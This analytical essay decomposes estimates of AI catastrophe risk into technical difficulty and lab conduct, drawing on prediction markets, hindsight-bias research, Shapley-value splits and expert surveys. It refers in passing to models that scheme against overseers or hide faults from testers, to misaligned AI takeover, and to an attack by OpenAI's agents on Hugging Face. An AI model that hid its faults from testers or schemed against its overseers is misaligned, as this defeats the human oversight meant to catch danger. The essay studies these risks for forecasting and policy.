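| OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic announces a pause in all large training runs before 2026 | 4% in January 2025, 2.5% in June, 0.1% in November | None by November 2025 |
| Three or more frontier labs jointly commit to constrain their AI's capabilities before 2026 | 10% in June 2025, 0.5% in November | None by November 2025 |
| OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind or xAI pauses any AI training or development for safety reasons before 2027 | 13% in June 2026 | OpenAI paused training in September 2026 |

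The numbers in the table fall mostly because the deadline was getting closer, so they don't show that forecasters lost faith in the labs. If the chance of a pause was 4% with a year to go and was spread evenly across the months, it would be about 2.3% with seven months left, close to the 2.5% that forecasters gave in June. The 0.1% is likewise low mostly because little time was left, which makes it poor evidence of foresight.

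Forecasters on Metaculus' *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement committing ...* (2023) still gave the joint commitment a 10% chance in June 2025, after OpenAI had disbanded its Superalignment team and rewritten its framework. By November the forecast was 0.5%. The June figure is low, but it suggests that forecasters had not ruled out cooperation between labs. *AI risk and policy forecasts from Metaculus and FLI's AI*, which describes an exercise with the Future of Life Institute, likewise treated whether labs would cooperate or compete as one of two key uncertainties in planning for 2030. If careful forecasters had all assumed a race, they would have had little reason to build scenarios around that question.

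The third event is OpenAI's 11-day pause. Three months earlier, traders on Solflare's prediction market *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons before 2027?* put the chance at 13%. The pause seems to meet the market's rules, which did not require it to be long or voluntary in spirit. If a pessimist had said 2%, the pause would favour the market over the pessimist by a ratio of 6.5, while a year without any pause would have favoured the pessimist by only 1.1. People who expected the labs never to stop therefore need to explain why they were wrong, though many of them would reasonably answer that they had meant a pause made before an accident.

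jleibowich and will_aldred (2023), two Metaculus users, asked whether labs would pause any of their models before 2025 because they had detected dangerous capabilities. They opened the question in September 2023, the month Anthropic published the first safety framework, and it resolved as No for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The existence of a question shows that someone thought the event possible. It doesn't show that anyone expected it.

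The same caution applies to departures. *Will Ilya Sutskever still lead OpenAI's Superalignment team at the end of 2024?* was originally a question in a forecasting contest for that year. A surviving copy shows a 5% chance, but that figure dates from after he had resigned, so it does not show that forecasters saw his departure coming.

Prices can also reflect leaks. *A Manifold market leaked the AI extinction statement* examines a play-money market on whether a statement like the one lab leaders signed in May 2023 would appear. So few people were trading that bets worth about three dollars made the price jump, and users suspected that some traders had inside information. If so, the price rose because somebody already knew about the statement, and the rise doesn't indicate whether an outsider could have predicted it.

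### What about expectations nobody published?

A forecaster can fairly object that this test confuses believing something with publishing it. Bayes' rule applies to what people believed, and they had good reasons to keep quiet. A researcher who hoped to work at a lab, or to persuade one, might not want to publish a 90% chance that it would break its word. Lab conduct is also hard to turn into a scorable question. *Long list of AI questions* says that fewer of its questions would suit a site with strict rules, and many are worded so that a council would have to judge the answer.

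The objection is right that Clara's own estimate should rise by the same amount whether or not she told anyone what she expected. But she still needs to know what she expected, and her memory is subject to hindsight bias. Fischhoff and Beyth also asked students who had never given a forecast what they would have said. Their answers leaned towards what had happened in much the same way as those of students who had written their forecasts down. Writing down a forecast therefore seems to help mainly if the forecaster later looks it up.

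Listeners have reason to discount a claim of foresight even if the person making it is sincere. Suppose 30% of the people in a discussion really had expected labs to weaken their commitments, and all of them say so. If hindsight leads half of the others to say the same, 65% of the group will claim foresight, and fewer than half of those claims will be true.

Private evidence can fill some of the gap, because old emails, messages to colleagues and decisions that involved a sacrifice can be dated. A funder who moved money from alignment research to regulation in 2022, citing distrust of the labs, has better evidence that they expected the labs' conduct than someone who published a vague warning. Someone who joined a lab's safety team that year because they trusted its promises would find it harder to claim they had expected the lab to break them.

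### Shock at something one had predicted

People also make the opposite mistake of judging an outcome less foreseeable once they know it, and sometimes they make both mistakes at once. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants rated an outcome about 13 points less foreseeable and about 9 points less inevitable after learning it than they had before. Yet their memories of what they had expected moved about 7 points towards the outcome, so they remembered their forecasts as better than they were.

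The claim "nobody could have seen this coming" should therefore face the same test as "we always expected this", and a single old text can be enough to refute the first claim. OpenAI published a warning about racing with GPT-4 in March 2023, so anyone at the company who called competitive pressure on testing unforeseeable in 2025 would have had to overlook it.

Someone who had predicted pressure to hurry may still be shocked when it arrives, as Carlsmith was by progress he had expected in the abstract. The Financial Times report's contrast between months and days of testing is also far more memorable than a sentence about racing in a technical document. To tell how much of the report was new to them, readers can compare it with what they had written before. OpenAI's 2023 warning already covered the pressure to hurry, but not the size of the cut in testing or the missing tests on fine-tuned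 models. For someone who had taken that warning seriously, only those two details should have changed their estimate much.

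## How can a catastrophe estimate be split into technical and institutional parts?

Forecasters who look up an old estimate will usually find only a total. Someone who wrote 25% in 2022 and says 25% today may have learned nothing important in between, or may have come to think worse of the labs and better of the chances of solving alignment, with the two changes roughly cancelling out. A reader can't tell which happened from the total alone.

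A catastrophe estimate can be split using a distinction from *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, where Carlsmith separates the "problem profile", the technical facts that determine how hard alignment is, from the "competence profile", how well civilization can respond to them. Nature sets the problem profile, which includes whether a given way of training models tends to make them scheme against their overseers. People have more control over the competence profile. It includes both how well researchers can make new systems safe and how well anyone can track the risks, so the labs' haste is evidence about only part of it.

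### Four cases

Suppose that alignment is either hard or easy, and that labs are either careful or hurried. That makes four combinations. The overall estimate is the probability of each combination (P) times the risk of catastrophe in it (R), added up:

Total = P(easy, careful) × R(easy, careful) + P(easy, hurried) × R(easy, hurried) + P(hard, careful) × R(hard, careful) + P(hard, hurried) × R(hard, hurried)

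Unlike Carlsmith's multiplied premises of 2021, this sum keeps difficulty and conduct fully apart. An invented forecaster, Ella, puts the risks as follows.

| | Careful labs | Hurried labs |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | 1% | 5% |
| Hard problem | 20% | 60% |

Ella thinks the problem is equally likely to be hard or easy, and she assumes for now that its difficulty doesn't affect how labs behave. If she gives a 70% chance that labs hurry, her risk estimate is 3.8% for an easy problem (0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 5%) and 48% for a hard one. Her total is the average of the two, 25.9%. It would be 17.1% if she gave a 30% chance that labs hurry, and 31.4% if she gave a 95% chance.

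As with Clara, lab conduct alone can raise Ella's estimate only up to a limit, which for her is 32.5%. Haste adds four percentage points to the risk if the problem is easy and forty if it is hard.

Suppose that after watching the labs for three years, Ella raises the chance that they hurry from 70% to 95%. Over the same period, she reads some encouraging research and lowers the chance that the problem is hard from 50% to 35%. Her total falls from 25.9% to 23.4%, even though the labs' conduct alarmed her. Without the encouraging research, it would have risen to 31.4%. Someone who saw only the totals might wrongly conclude that the labs' conduct had not affected her view, or had even reassured her.

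### Which change did what?

There is no single way to divide Ella's change between the labs and the research, because the share credited to each depends on which opinion she changes first.

| Order of changes | Due to lab conduct | Due to difficulty | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct, then difficulty | +5.50 points | −7.98 points | −2.48 points |
| Difficulty, then conduct | +4.15 points | −6.63 points | −2.48 points |
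| Average of both orders | +4.83 points | −7.31 points | −2.48 points |

Haste raises the risk of catastrophe mostly when the technical problem is hard. If Ella still thinks a hard problem is 50% likely when she updates on the labs' conduct, their haste adds five and a half percentage points to her catastrophe estimate. If she has already lowered that figure to 35%, the same haste adds about four.

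The two orders differ by little more than a point here, but by far more if she asks what share of her whole estimate is technical. Of her original 25.9%, one point would remain even with an easy problem and careful labs, which leaves 24.9 points to divide. If she first learned that the problem was easy, her estimate would drop by 22.1 points, then by another 2.8 when she learned that labs were careful, so the technical share would be 89%. If she learned that labs were careful first, her estimate would drop by 15.4 points, then by another 9.5 when she learned that the problem was easy, so the technical share would be 38%.

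Ella could therefore use the same four risks to argue that her worry is mostly technical or that it is mostly institutional. An easy technical problem and careful labs would each prevent many of the same disasters, so adding the reductions in risk that each would achieve alone counts those disasters twice. The sum is 37.5 points, which is more than the total risk.

One remedy is to average each factor's contribution over both orders. That gives the technical part 15.8 points and the institutional part 9.1, or about 63% and 37% of the total. This average is called the Shapley value, after Lloyd Shapley, who proposed it in 1953. Game theorists also use it to divide a joint venture's profits among its partners. The parts always add up to the total, and the result doesn't depend on which factor is counted first.

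But each factor's average contribution depends on how many factors are counted. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 60% if alignment is hard and labs hurry, and zero otherwise. If both conditions hold, each factor gets 30 percentage points. If we add a third necessary condition, that governments fail to intervene, and it also holds, each factor gets 20 points. The technical share falls from a half to a third, even though nobody has learned anything new about alignment.

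Counting ways to survive instead of ways to fail raises a related problem. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four ways to survive in *AI Survival Stories*. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research. If extremely powerful AI arrives anyway, its goals might keep it from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the systems that would. The first two can overlap, since people might ban research that was never going to succeed. Counting such a case under either one gives the same total, because the method is to estimate how likely each safeguard is to succeed if the previous ones have failed.

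Suppose scientific barriers have a 20% chance of preventing a catastrophe and a ban has a 30% chance, independently. If we count the barriers first, they contribute 20 percentage points and the ban contributes 24 (30% of the remaining 80). If we count the ban first, it contributes 30 and the barriers contribute 14. The total is 44% either way. This is a good way to estimate the risk, but it can't settle whether the danger comes from the science or from the institutions, because each one's share depends on which we count first.

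Most decisions don't require knowing what share of the risk is technical and what share is institutional. A funder needs to know what a particular project would achieve. Research that lowered Ella's chance of a hard problem from 50% to 45% would reduce her total by 2.2 points if she thinks hurried labs are 70% likely, and by 2.7 points if she thinks they are 95% likely. But some safety techniques are slow or expensive, and perhaps only careful labs would use them. If such a technique halved the risk for careful labs facing a hard problem, from 20% to 10%, it would reduce her total by 1.5 points with hurried labs at 70%, but by only 0.25 points with hurried labs at 95%. Bad news about the labs is therefore a reason to prefer techniques quick and inexpensive enough that even hurried labs would use them, but it doesn't make alignment research in general less valuable.

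### If the parts are linked

So far Ella has assumed that labs are equally likely to hurry whether alignment is hard or easy. That may well be wrong, because labs may become more careful if alignment is visibly hard. Carlsmith expected that an AI with openly hostile plans would greatly alarm lab leaders, and OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 after tests exposed its faults.

The institutional part can also affect the technical part, because labs that hurry leave less time to solve the problem. Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, argues this in an 80,000 Hours Podcast interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). He thinks it is probably impossible to build an aligned superintelligence at the maximum possible speed, just as nobody can build a safe car while spending nothing on seat belts and airbags. Developers may need time to stop and restart training repeatedly, so a problem that is manageable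 over ten years could be hopeless over three months.

Ella can represent these links by changing only how often a hard problem and hurried labs occur together. Her overall probabilities stay at 50% for a hard problem and 70% for hurried labs.

| How difficulty and haste are related | Chance that labs hurry if hard / if easy | Total at first | Chance of a hard problem, once sure that labs hurry | Total, once sure that labs hurry |
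|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hard problem makes labs careful | 50% / 90% | 22.3% | 36% | 24.6% |
| No relation | 70% / 70% | 25.9% | 50% | 32.5% |
| Hard problems and hurried labs go together | 90% / 50% | 29.5% | 64% | 40.4% |

The starting totals differ by seven points, but the effect of the labs' conduct on Ella's estimate differs more. Becoming certain that labs hurry raises her estimate by about two points in the top row, almost seven in the middle row and eleven in the bottom row. Two people could agree on how likely labs were to hurry, how hard the problem was, and the risk in all four cases, and still reasonably disagree about how much the labs' haste should worry them.

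The top row also shows that one piece of evidence can produce both of the opposite changes in Ella's story. If she thinks labs would have slowed down after finding a hard problem, their haste is a sign that they haven't found one, so she lowers her estimate of the chance of a hard problem from 50% to 36%. Defenders of the labs could fairly make this argument, since people who work with the most advanced models every day know things outsiders don't.

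The argument works only to the extent that labs can see the difficulty and are free to respond to it. Kokotajlo, like Carlsmith, worries most about systems that hide their faults from testers. If the dangerous kind of difficulty is invisible, labs will hurry whether or not it exists, so their haste is not evidence either way. Competition also weakens the argument, because a lab that sees a hard problem may still hurry for fear of a rival. The middle row seems to describe hidden faults better than the top row does, though the top row is probably partly right about faults that show up in tests.

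The same worry applies to estimates with more than two parts. Cappelen and colleagues use a "Swiss cheese" model, in which humanity survives if any one safeguard holds. If four safeguards each fail half the time, independently, all four fail about 6% of the time. If they fail for the same reason, all four could fail as much as half the time. Cappelen and colleagues argue that the challenge to each safeguard is structurally independent of the others. This is hard to accept for competition, which they treat as an obstacle to a ban, because it also leaves labs less time to align their systems and watch over them.

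### Asking about the parts separately

In May 2021, a researcher at MIRI tried to measure something like the technical and institutional parts. He sent a survey to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and two university centres, or who had recently left OpenAI. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity hadn't done enough technical safety research. He also asked how likely it was that this would happen because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended.

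Forty-four people responded, a response rate of about 38%. The median estimate was 20% for the risk from too little research and 30% for the risk from AI systems not doing what was intended. The means were about 30% and 40%, and individual answers ranged from about 2% to 98%.

These figures seem to imply that enough research would remove most of the danger from misaligned systems. Ella would answer similarly, putting the total at 25.9% and saying that 22.1 points of it would disappear if research made the problem easy. But the survey didn't ask how much would disappear if labs were perfectly careful and the research stayed as it was. Ella's answer to that is 15.4 points, more than half of her total. The survey used only the order that starts with research, which makes the technical part look largest.

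Respondents' comments suggest that the survey didn't hold institutions fixed either. As an example of enough research, it described ten thousand first-rate researchers working for two hundred subjective years before advanced AI arrives. One respondent, who had answered 25% and 30%, pointed out that a civilization willing to wait that long would already have removed most of the risk through its patience. Another, who had answered 15% and 30%, assumed that the researchers would give a blueprint to whoever was building the AI, who might then ignore it. If the researchers were to build the AI themselves, this respondent would have answered about 30% for both.

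Subtracting the estimate for too little research from the estimate for misaligned systems doesn't isolate the institutional part either. One respondent gave 26% for too little research and 66% for misaligned systems, and explained the gap partly by saying that developers might apply a solution badly or not at all, and that those who did apply it might be at a competitive disadvantage. But the same person also mentioned that alignment might be impossible, which is a technical reason. Another respondent gave 68% and 63%, having counted a failure to use the research as a failure to do enough of it. A few people gave a higher figure for too little research than for misaligned systems, so subtraction would give them a negative institutional risk.

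The averages also depend on who responded. The five respondents who said they worked at MIRI gave an average estimate of 80% for catastrophe from AI systems not doing what was intended, while those who named another employer averaged 28%. The researcher warned that people's views might have affected whether they replied, and many respondents said their own numbers were unstable.

Another survey shows how much these things matter. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, ac and jonasschuett, 2021) was sent to 135 researchers in August 2020, and 75 responded. Their median probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10%, including both misuse by people and AI going wrong by itself. That was a third of the MIRI researcher's median for misaligned systems alone, even though the combined risk can't be lower than the risk from misaligned systems.

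The surveys reached somewhat different people, and only one respondent to the earlier survey gave MIRI as an employer. The earlier survey also asked people to pick from a list with fourteen options below 10% and two above 90%, which may have nudged them towards low answers. Whatever the explanation, subtracting a figure in one survey from a figure in the other is not a sound way to find the technical share.

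Respondents to the 2020 survey also estimated the risk if people with certain views, such as effective altruists, did no further work on AI safety and governance. The median rose from 10% to 25%. Because the same respondents gave estimates with and without this work, the comparison is cleaner than one between surveys. But the question combined research and governance, so their effects can't be separated.

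People who agree on how to divide the risk can still disagree widely about its size. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* notes that reviewers who used the framework in Carlsmith's report reached estimates that differed by a factor of roughly a million. Dividing an estimate can at least show where two people disagree.

### Changing the response to the same problem

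Another approach is to ask one person to estimate the risk of catastrophe under better and worse institutional responses. The person's view of the technical problem should stay roughly the same across the estimates, so the differences between them ought to reflect the institutional response.

Kokotajlo's answers in July 2026 come close to this split. His group, the AI Futures Project, had just published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which proposes that the United States and China agree to ban runaway AI progress, verify that each is complying, and spend about a decade developing AI more slowly and openly. The group gives something like this a 5–20% chance of happening. If it does happen, Kokotajlo still puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%. Under current conditions, he thinks AI systems would more likely than not turn on us.

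Suppose "more likely than not" means a 55% risk without the deal. The deal would then reduce the risk by forty points, to 15%. If the deal is 5% likely, the overall risk is 53%, and if it is 20% likely, the overall risk is 47%. The full range of opinion in his group about the deal's likelihood therefore changes the estimate by only six points, even though the deal itself would change the risk by forty.

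The forty points reflect more than institutions. The 15% covers any total catastrophe, while his remark about current conditions covers only AI systems turning on people. The 15% also assumes a world that has made the deal, which may have more capable governments than ours or may have had a serious scare that made the danger obvious. Either would affect the risk independently of the deal itself. Ideally, one would ask him to estimate the risk if the deal appeared tomorrow with everything else unchanged.

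*distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* summarizes a supplement to the same plan that considers a weaker response. The supplement, which describes itself as a very rough draft, assumes that a responsible company leads its rivals by one to twelve months and that its managers will make very large sacrifices to reduce the risk, such as slowing down for several months. Even then, it says, a takeover by misaligned AI is "arguably the most likely outcome", and companies will probably behave much less reasonably than this in practice.

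If that is right, Ella's 20% for careful labs facing a hard problem is probably too low, although the supplement gives no figure and the most likely of several outcomes can have a probability below 50%. The supplement also suggests that her "careful labs" category combines how conscientious the companies are with how much time they have. The leading company in this scenario is about as conscientious as anyone could hope, and its main problem is having only a few months. In Plan A, governments give everyone a decade. Lab conduct in 2023–2025 is good evidence of how conscientious the companies are, but much weaker evidence of how much time governments might eventually give them.

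The technical and institutional parts are also hard to separate when the concern is a lack of time. Kokotajlo thinks alignment would probably take humans working alone more than a decade. He thinks people would probably solve it if they had a decade, help from many trustworthy AI researchers, and carried out the plan really well, but he doesn't expect them to get that chance. He thinks the problem needs years and the labs will give it months, so his pessimism could be counted as either technical or institutional.

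Ella could avoid the difficulty by separately estimating how many years of careful work alignment needs and how many it will get. Suppose she thinks it equally likely to need one year, five years or twenty. The chance that the work won't be finished is then one in three if labs and governments allow ten years, and two in three if they allow two. Cutting the two years to eighteen months wouldn't change that chance, even if it looked reckless, but cutting them to six months would make it certain that the work wouldn't be finished.

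## Did technical pessimism fall, hold steady or gain an institutional addition?

Ella could see how her views had changed because she kept separate figures for the technical problem and for the labs. Very few real people have done that, but surveys and dated statements give some idea of what happened to technical pessimism between 2022 and 2026.

If technical pessimism fell as researchers got better at making models behave, we would expect people to call alignment easier than they used to and to worry mostly about companies and governments. If it held steady, we would expect them to describe the problem in 2026 much as they did in 2022, and for the same reasons. If it gained an institutional addition, we would expect them to still call alignment hard but also to blame careless labs or weak governments, which they hadn't done before.

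Total estimates can't distinguish between these hypotheses. Opposite changes can nearly cancel out, as Ella's did, and a total can also rise because someone expects powerful AI sooner. Showing that someone added an institutional reason requires an earlier statement of theirs that lacks it. In 2021, Soares already expected labs to bungle, so he could repeat that in 2026 without having added a new reason.

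### Published AI researchers

The longest series of answers comes from AI Impacts' survey of AI researchers, which Katja Grace led in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, as she explains in the organization's *FAQ*. The wording has changed little. The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes that year's questions as nearly identical to those of 2022.

| Round | Researchers | Median chance of extinction or similar disempowerment | Year by which machines have an even chance of beating people at every task | Want more safety research |
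|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | 5% | 2059 | 69% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 5% | 2047 | 70% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 72% |

The results of the December 2024 round came out only in September 2026. The median risk estimate had doubled since 2023, but the mean had risen only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when few people have changed their minds. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), 51% of respondents to the three versions of the question gave an answer of at least 10%. If two in every hundred respondents had said 5% instead, the combined median would have been below 10%.

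The wording of a question can change survey results as much as a year of events can. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on how AI Impacts worded the question. The 2024 figure is at the top of that range.

AI Impacts also asked different people each time. In 2022 it invited authors from two conferences, and about 17% responded. In 2024 it invited authors from six conferences and journals, and about 10% responded. The organizers thought the 2024 sample probably had too few people from frontier labs, because those companies now publish less of their research. Those researchers would have seen most of the labs' conduct. The 2024 survey also came before some of that conduct. By December 2024, OpenAI had disbanded its Superalignment team, but it rewrote its framework and reportedly cut its testing time to days only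 later.

Respondents to the main question estimate the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Someone who answers 10% may think that alignment is hard, that labs are careless, or that a dictator will misuse AI. People often leave out these details when they repeat the result. Aaron Scher of MIRI, speaking in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), described the median view as about a 10% chance that AI "kills us all if we keep building it". But the question also covers permanent disempowerment, and respondents aren't told to assume that development continues.

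Another version of the question is about catastrophe caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. In both 2022 and 2023, the median answer was 10%, twice the median for the general question, although losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe. Different people answered each version, but the results suggest that respondents don't add up the possible causes before answering. Even this version doesn't isolate the technical problem, since people might be unable to control AI either because no method exists or because a lab in a hurry didn't use one.

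In the 2023 round of its survey, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), AI Impacts also asked how hard the alignment problem is compared with other problems in AI. More than half of those asked thought it was harder, but they did not generally think it was more valuable to work on at the time. This suggests that many saw it as hard but not yet urgent.

The share of researchers who wanted society to give safety research a higher priority barely changed between 2022 and 2024. This is weak evidence that technical pessimism held steady, since a collapse should have lowered that share, but people can also want more safety research for institutional reasons, such as a belief that labs neglect it. The sharpest change in the table is in the date by which researchers expected machines to outperform people, which moved 17 years closer over the same period. This could explain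 the rise in estimated risk without any change of opinion about alignment or the labs.

The best guess is therefore that technical pessimism held steady among published AI researchers as a group. These surveys don't show whether researchers added institutional worries to it.

Many of these researchers may not have thought much about alignment. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety. Their estimates may therefore reflect a general feeling about AI more than an opinion about the technical problem.

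### Surveys that separate the dangers

In early October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers who had published or contributed to papers on AI, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Asked for the main danger of the next ten years, 37.9% chose malicious use, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that another 28.2% chose structural effects, such as a few companies gaining too much power, and that fewer chose alignment.

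This poll came a few weeks after Coxon's resignation and the news that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so alignment was a familiar topic. But a ranking doesn't measure how pessimistic people are. Someone can think alignment is extremely hard and still expect criminals to cause more trouble within ten years. Similarly, in the AI Impacts survey in December 2024, 83% of respondents thought that AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. Neither malicious use nor concentrated power is quite what institutional pessimism means here, since both could happen even if every lab tested its models carefully.

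*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closer to separating the problem from the response. It surveyed 272 experts on 24 risks in late 2025, using the Delphi method, in which people answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. The experts gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual, but only five remained above 10% when they assumed that people would take pragmatic steps to reduce the risks.

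So these experts thought realistic measures would bring thirteen of the risks below the 10% line. They apparently saw much of the danger as depending on whether anyone took those measures. However, the study's bar for a catastrophe was low, since a loss of over $100 billion was enough, and a severe hurricane can cost that much. The study also can't show a trend, because nobody had asked the same experts the same questions in 2022.

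### People who work on the risk

The newest survey of people who specialize in AI risk dates from February 2026. The organizers of a private summit on existential risks asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. They described the attendees as leaders and key thinkers in the field. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25%, the mean was 34%, and the range was 5% to 95%.

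The medians were 10% in the specialist survey of August 2020, 30% in that of May 2021 and 25% in the later summit survey. These differences more likely reflect who responded and what they were asked than a sudden panic followed by a slight recovery. Each survey asked a different question, and the summit's attendees included many people who worked on policy or ran organizations.

The summit survey is more useful as evidence of attendees' priorities. Attendees could pick up to three areas that most needed a lot more money and staff, and the most popular choices were advocacy, policy and governance, advocacy aimed at companies, and relations between China and the United States. Only 15% chose technical AI safety research, which ranked tenth out of fourteen. On a separate question, 43 of the 59 wanted more effort on the danger of people using AI to seize power, while attendees leaned slightly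 against more effort on takeover by misaligned AI.

These answers are what one would expect from an institutional addition, but they also fit the view that technical research already has plenty of money, because the question was about where additional resources would help most. A funder could think alignment is extremely hard and still see more value in hiring another lobbyist than another researcher. In their memos, attendees disagreed about how well alignment itself was going. Some thought developers had substantially reduced the worrying behaviour in recent models, while others thought current models were misaligned in a way that would be existentially dangerous in more capable ones.

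A critic who knew the event objected that the organizers had chosen attendees from one intellectual circle and given them widely read memos urging more attention to human takeovers before reporting that the attendees wanted this. An organizer replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos and would already have thought about these questions. Both may be right, but the objection about selection is hard to answer, since another critic listed several groups concerned about AI, including MIRI and the campaigners for a pause, that may have had too little say.

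The survey evidence moderately favours the view that specialists outside the labs added institutional concerns to their technical ones, though this shows up mostly in their priorities. Their technical views seem to have diverged more than they shifted overall.

### Two colleagues on the same models

Jan Leike, the former head of OpenAI's Superalignment team, is the best-known case of growing technical optimism. He was already optimistic in late 2022, when he explained why he thought OpenAI's approach could work. Under his plan, people would build an AI system about as capable as a human researcher, make sure they could trust it, and have it do much of the remaining alignment research, so they would not have to align a superintelligence by themselves. In January 2026, when he was working at Anthropic, he wrote that alignment was not solved but increasingly looked solvable, partly because newer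 models misbehaved less often in automated tests.

Between those statements, Leike left OpenAI because he disagreed with its leaders about priorities. His technical pessimism seems to have fallen from an already low level, while his trust in OpenAI fell much further. He wrote the later statement six months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so it doesn't show his views after the attack.

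His colleague Evan Hubinger drew a different conclusion from much the same models. In a November 2025 essay, he agreed that current models were fairly well aligned, but argued that alignment remained hard and unsolved because developers hadn't yet reached the hardest parts. In his view, people can still check most of what today's models do, but that will become much harder when the models understand the work better than the people checking it, and when developers train them on long tasks in which gaining power and resources helps them succeed.

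Leike and Hubinger mainly disagree about how informative the good behaviour of current models is. Suppose someone thinks alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and that if it is easy, there is a 90% chance models would behave this well by now. If that chance is still 70% when alignment is hard, because the hard parts come later, then seeing good behaviour lowers the probability that alignment is hard only from 50% to about 44%. If the chance is instead 30%, because a hard problem would usually have caused trouble already, the probability falls to 25%. The difference comes entirely from what the person assumes a hard problem would look like at this stage, and experiments on current models can settle only part of that.

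Hubinger qualified his September 2026 estimate of over 10%. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that he thought current risks were low and that the danger would come later if proper safeguards were missing. His position fits steady technical pessimism. The estimate also depends partly on institutions, since they would have to provide the safeguards, but this doesn't show that he had changed his mind about the labs.

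### Christiano and MIRI

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, published an unusually detailed breakdown of his AI risk estimates in April 2023. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, with 15 points from systems that humans build and 7 from even smarter systems that those AIs build later. He added 9 points for most people dying in some other way within ten years of powerful AI, and 15 for humanity irreversibly spoiling its future without either a takeover or mass death, for a total of 46%. He warned that he gave different numbers on different days, usually without having learned anything new.

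Of that 46-point total, 24 points were for catastrophes other than AI takeover, so Christiano was giving a lot of weight to human failings before most of the disputed lab conduct. But his breakdown sorts catastrophes by what happens, not by why nobody prevented them, so the 22 points for takeover could reflect a hard technical problem, hurried labs or both.

In September 2026, Christiano said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible and catastrophic loss of control very soon, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). This strongly suggests that he had become more worried about the near future, but it is poor evidence about anything else, including whether his overall estimate of the risk had risen. He gave no number, and his earlier figures had no near-term deadline, so he could have kept the 22% unchanged while expecting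 the danger years earlier.

Views at MIRI have changed least. In 2022, Yudkowsky said his outlook was grim mainly for technical reasons. The 2025 book he wrote with Soares makes the same kind of argument, which doesn't depend on a lab breaking its word. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, they argue that AI has no natural ceiling at human level, that engineers can't inspect neural networks' plans because they grow the networks instead of designing them, and that a system able to rewrite itself won't keep the goals its developers specified.

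Scher repeated the position in November 2026, telling TVW that superintelligent AI would go "catastrophically wrong" if people built it with current methods and understanding. MIRI's technical pessimism therefore held steady. Its staff have criticized the labs harshly, but Yudkowsky was already doing that in 2017, so little of this criticism counts as an institutional addition.

### Broken promises and disappointing research

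The clearest institutional addition comes from someone who co-wrote the original proposal for responsible scaling policies. In April 2026, this person asked whether the AI safety community had already lost. They answered no, but gave five reasons why they had become more pessimistic about the plan the community was following in 2024.

One of the five reasons was that companies seemed unlikely to keep voluntary commitments when acting alone. The author pointed out that many of the later policies never mention withdrawing a model, and that xAI had plausibly already violated its own. Two other reasons were also institutional. The American government had turned against AI safety, and the safety community had put so much of its talent into Anthropic that it hardly existed independently, which would be a serious problem if Anthropic were wrong about something important. A reader thought the claim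 about Anthropic was exaggerated, since many safety organizations have nothing to do with the company. The fourth reason was that AI was improving so quickly that it could automate nearly all programming by 2028, which left less time for any plan.

The only technical reason was that ambitious research had mostly not paid off. The author mentioned mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what is happening inside a model, and several programmes that were more theoretical and aimed to solve large parts of the alignment problem rigorously. People were still working on all of these, but none had produced a major success.

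Disappointing research is some evidence that alignment was hard all along. Suppose the ambitious programmes had a 40% chance of succeeding by 2026 if alignment is easy and a 10% chance if it is hard. Their failure then raises the chance that alignment is hard from 50% to 60%. With Ella's original figures, her total goes from 25.9% to 30.3%. If she also raises the chance that labs hurry from 70% to 95%, it reaches 36.7%. She has then become more pessimistic about both alignment and the labs, so lab conduct accounts for only part of the increase.

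The labs' conduct was new evidence for people who had put their hopes in the policies, as this author's earlier proposal shows. The post is less useful for measuring the size of the change, because it gives no probabilities.

### Three estimates that moved

The writer whose estimate rests on eleven claims put the risk at 3.38% in 2025 and 17.42% in 2026. Most of this fivefold increase came from a change of method rather than new events, since the writer's raw calculation rose only from 37.5% to 42.2%. In 2025, the writer cut the raw figure by more than a factor of ten, partly because superforecasters expected much less risk and partly because AI developers and officials would presumably have noticed a serious danger. In 2026, the writer gave superforecasters less weight and stopped deferring to the developers and officials.

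If the writer had applied the new method to the old raw figure, the estimate would already have been about 15.5% in 2025, so about twelve of the fourteen points came from the method and about two from new evidence. But the writer changed the method partly for an institutional reason, having decided that developers can see a risk and carry on anyway, because they think the benefits are worth it or because they can't stop unless their rivals do too.

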